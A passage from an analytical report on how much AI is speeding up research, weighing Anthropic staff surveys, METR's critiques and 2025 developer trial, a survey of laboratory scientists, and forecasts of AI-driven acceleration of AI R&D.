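| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | 4 times | 1.8 times |
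| Internal models (autumn 2026) | About 12 times | 2.9 times |

METR's estimate for October is about 2, or about 1.7 counting only the part it attributes to AI. Those figures require 5.3 and 3.7 times the labour under Greenblatt's formula, so the staff's figure of 12 looks two to three times too high, though it is close to Cotra's estimate.

The figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey method changed each time. METR notes that fewer than 20 people answered the survey for Opus 4.6, while the Mythos Preview survey polled 130 people on Anthropic's Slack. Todd adds that such polls attract the employees who use AI most. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, its framing and how finely the questions distinguished between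 answers.

Staff can also report a large gain from AI without believing that it could do their job. Todd reports that in a separate poll of 18 Anthropic researchers, only one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level colleague. Four more gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with the respondents.

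### Speed and value

"Productivity" can mean how fast a researcher completes her tasks or how much value she produces. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. With AI, she does 39 hours of ordinary work at her usual speed, then spends one hour making an interactive display of her data that would have taken 41 hours by hand. The same tasks would have taken 80 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report that AI doubled her speed. But suppose the display is only as useful as two hours of her ordinary work, and she would never have built it without AI. Then AI has raised the value of her week by only 2.5%.

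Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics, researchers and founders, about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. Most did not work at AI companies. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median reported gain in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Faster research depends on the value of the work, so a survey of speed alone will probably exaggerate how much AI is helping.

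If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed, and the same proportion applied to them, their figure of 12 times would fall to between 5.6 and 8 times, which is closer to what Greenblatt's formula requires. METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys count tasks they would never have taken on without AI, but nobody has asked them both questions.

Respondents also found value hard to estimate. METR asked them how long the same work would have taken without AI, and what fraction of its value they could have produced without AI. Someone who answers "twice as long" to the first question should answer "half" to the second, but the typical answers didn't match. Seven people reported gains of at least ten times on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

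The sample is also weak, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers instead, because managers have to judge whether spending on AI is worthwhile and may be less biased than people rating themselves.

### What the 2025 trial showed

The best evidence that people misjudge their own speed comes from a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about as much. On average, they overestimated AI's effect on task time by 40 percentage points, according to METR's survey report.

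For example, a developer might have thought a ten-hour task took eight hours with AI when it took twelve. The developers had overstated their speed by a factor of 12/8, or 1.5. If that factor still held, a reported fourfold gain would be a gain of about 2.7, close to Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from Anthropic's code. But nobody knows whether it still holds. The developers in the trial were misjudging a small effect, and people who save days at a time may find the effect easier to notice.

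The slowdown result is out of date, because the tools of early 2025 were far weaker than the agents that now write most of Anthropic's code. METR's pilot on speeding up a training script found a large gain even between two models released months apart in 2026. METR also ran a second developer trial in late 2025, but it considers both trials hard to interpret because AI has already changed which tasks people choose to work on. Such trials are also becoming more expensive, since the group without AI needs longer and longer to do the same work.

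The trial may also have led some people to underestimate their gains. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group in its survey. METR thinks it more likely that knowing about the trial made their answers more accurate, but acknowledges that they might have overcorrected. In the spring, Todd cited the trial when he doubted the fourfold figure for Mythos Preview. He preferred Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times for labour, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Todd thought the model's unexpectedly high scores were most likely due to chance or an unusually large training run. METR's later findings at Anthropic make both explanations unlikely.

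### Laboratory science as a third case

In biology and chemistry, most ideas have to pass a physical test. If experiments limit research, AI should produce ideas in these fields faster than anyone can test them. *AI in Science: Early Insights*, by Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026), includes a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing. Hall describes the survey in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

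On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages of research, such as running experiments and collecting data.

Saving seven hours would let a scientist do 40 hours of work in 33, which is only about 1.2 times as fast. Among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

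Suppose a laboratory used to think of ten hypotheses a month and test all ten. If AI raises the number of hypotheses to 15 a month but the equipment and staff stay the same, the laboratory still tests 120 a year and its backlog grows by 60. It gains only if AI helps it pick the best 120 of the 180, which is the gain *TasteVal* measures in machine learning.

However, a growing backlog doesn't prove that experiments limit a field, because AI makes hypotheses so easy to produce that scientists may record many they would once have dismissed. The scientists also came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. But Google DeepMind staff describe the same pressure. The company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of its researchers and engineers, treats testing the expected increase in AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders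 and policymakers.

According to Hall, a prediction of what a protein does has to be tested in a living system, unlike a proof. Machine learning falls between mathematics and biology, because its experiments are slow and expensive but an AI agent can write, start and watch them without help. The Stanford biomedical data scientist James Zou says that laboratory machines can carry out only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

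The reports from these fields match the order we would expect if the need for experiments explains why AI speeds up some fields more than others. AI has transformed how mathematical problems are solved, roughly doubled the pace at one AI company, and saved laboratory scientists less than a day a week. But these three measures are hard to compare, and AI companies have put far more effort into improving their models at mathematics and coding than at biology. The growing backlog is stronger evidence, because it suggests that ideas are already arriving faster than tests even where AI is only moderately useful.

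### Forecasts of a threefold acceleration

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a small survey of eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The participants estimated the chance that AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

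The survey measured progress by *effective compute*, which combines larger training runs with better algorithms. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year from 2018, it would have risen a millionfold in six years. If progress were then three times as fast, effective compute would grow a thousandfold each year.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to grow much faster, and expected any acceleration to come mainly from improvements after pretraining. METR also asked what they would expect if AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts raised theirs only to 20.5%. The experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration above 50% only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

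The deadline is two years away, but the forecast already looks more plausible. METR's estimate for Anthropic compares the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was probably already faster than before. Todd notes that Epoch AI dates an earlier acceleration to the beginning of 2024. If the pace in that period was 1.6 times the average for 2018 to 2024, a further increase of 1.9 times would bring it to about three times that average. But the question concerned the best models from any company, and METR found a smaller acceleration of 1.4 times across all developers. The faster pace would also have to last for two years.

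Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. By Greenblatt's formula, a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times requires 1.4 to 2 times the labour, while the AI speed-up of 1.7 times implied by METR's figures requires 3.7 times. He must have underestimated how much AI would add to researchers' labour, or how much that labour would help, unless more research compute made up the difference. His error could also be small, since METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration at Anthropic were only 1.3 times.

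Anthropic's pace roughly doubled before AI could succeed at month-long projects or replace researchers, which the forecasters had treated as signs that a large acceleration might follow. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two open-ended research questions, human reviewers rejected both papers. AI can therefore speed up research a great deal before it can carry out research alone. Taking over most of the coding and making each researcher's choices quicker to try seems to have been enough.

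Predictions that the time needed to run experiments would prevent any large gain also look less likely now, at least for increases in labour of up to about tenfold. Most of Forethought's interviewees made the milder claim that experiments would become the main constraint once thinking was abundant, and this claim has not been weakened. A tenfold increase in labour is too small to show whether there is an upper limit.

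Mowshowitz reports that Todd, extrapolating from Anthropic's data on its own research, expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and, plausibly, to automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. This forecast extends a trend from a period when people still made most of the important decisions. If the trend holds, Anthropic would closely resemble the company that the five researchers imagined in 2024, with far more thinking available than experiments to inform it.
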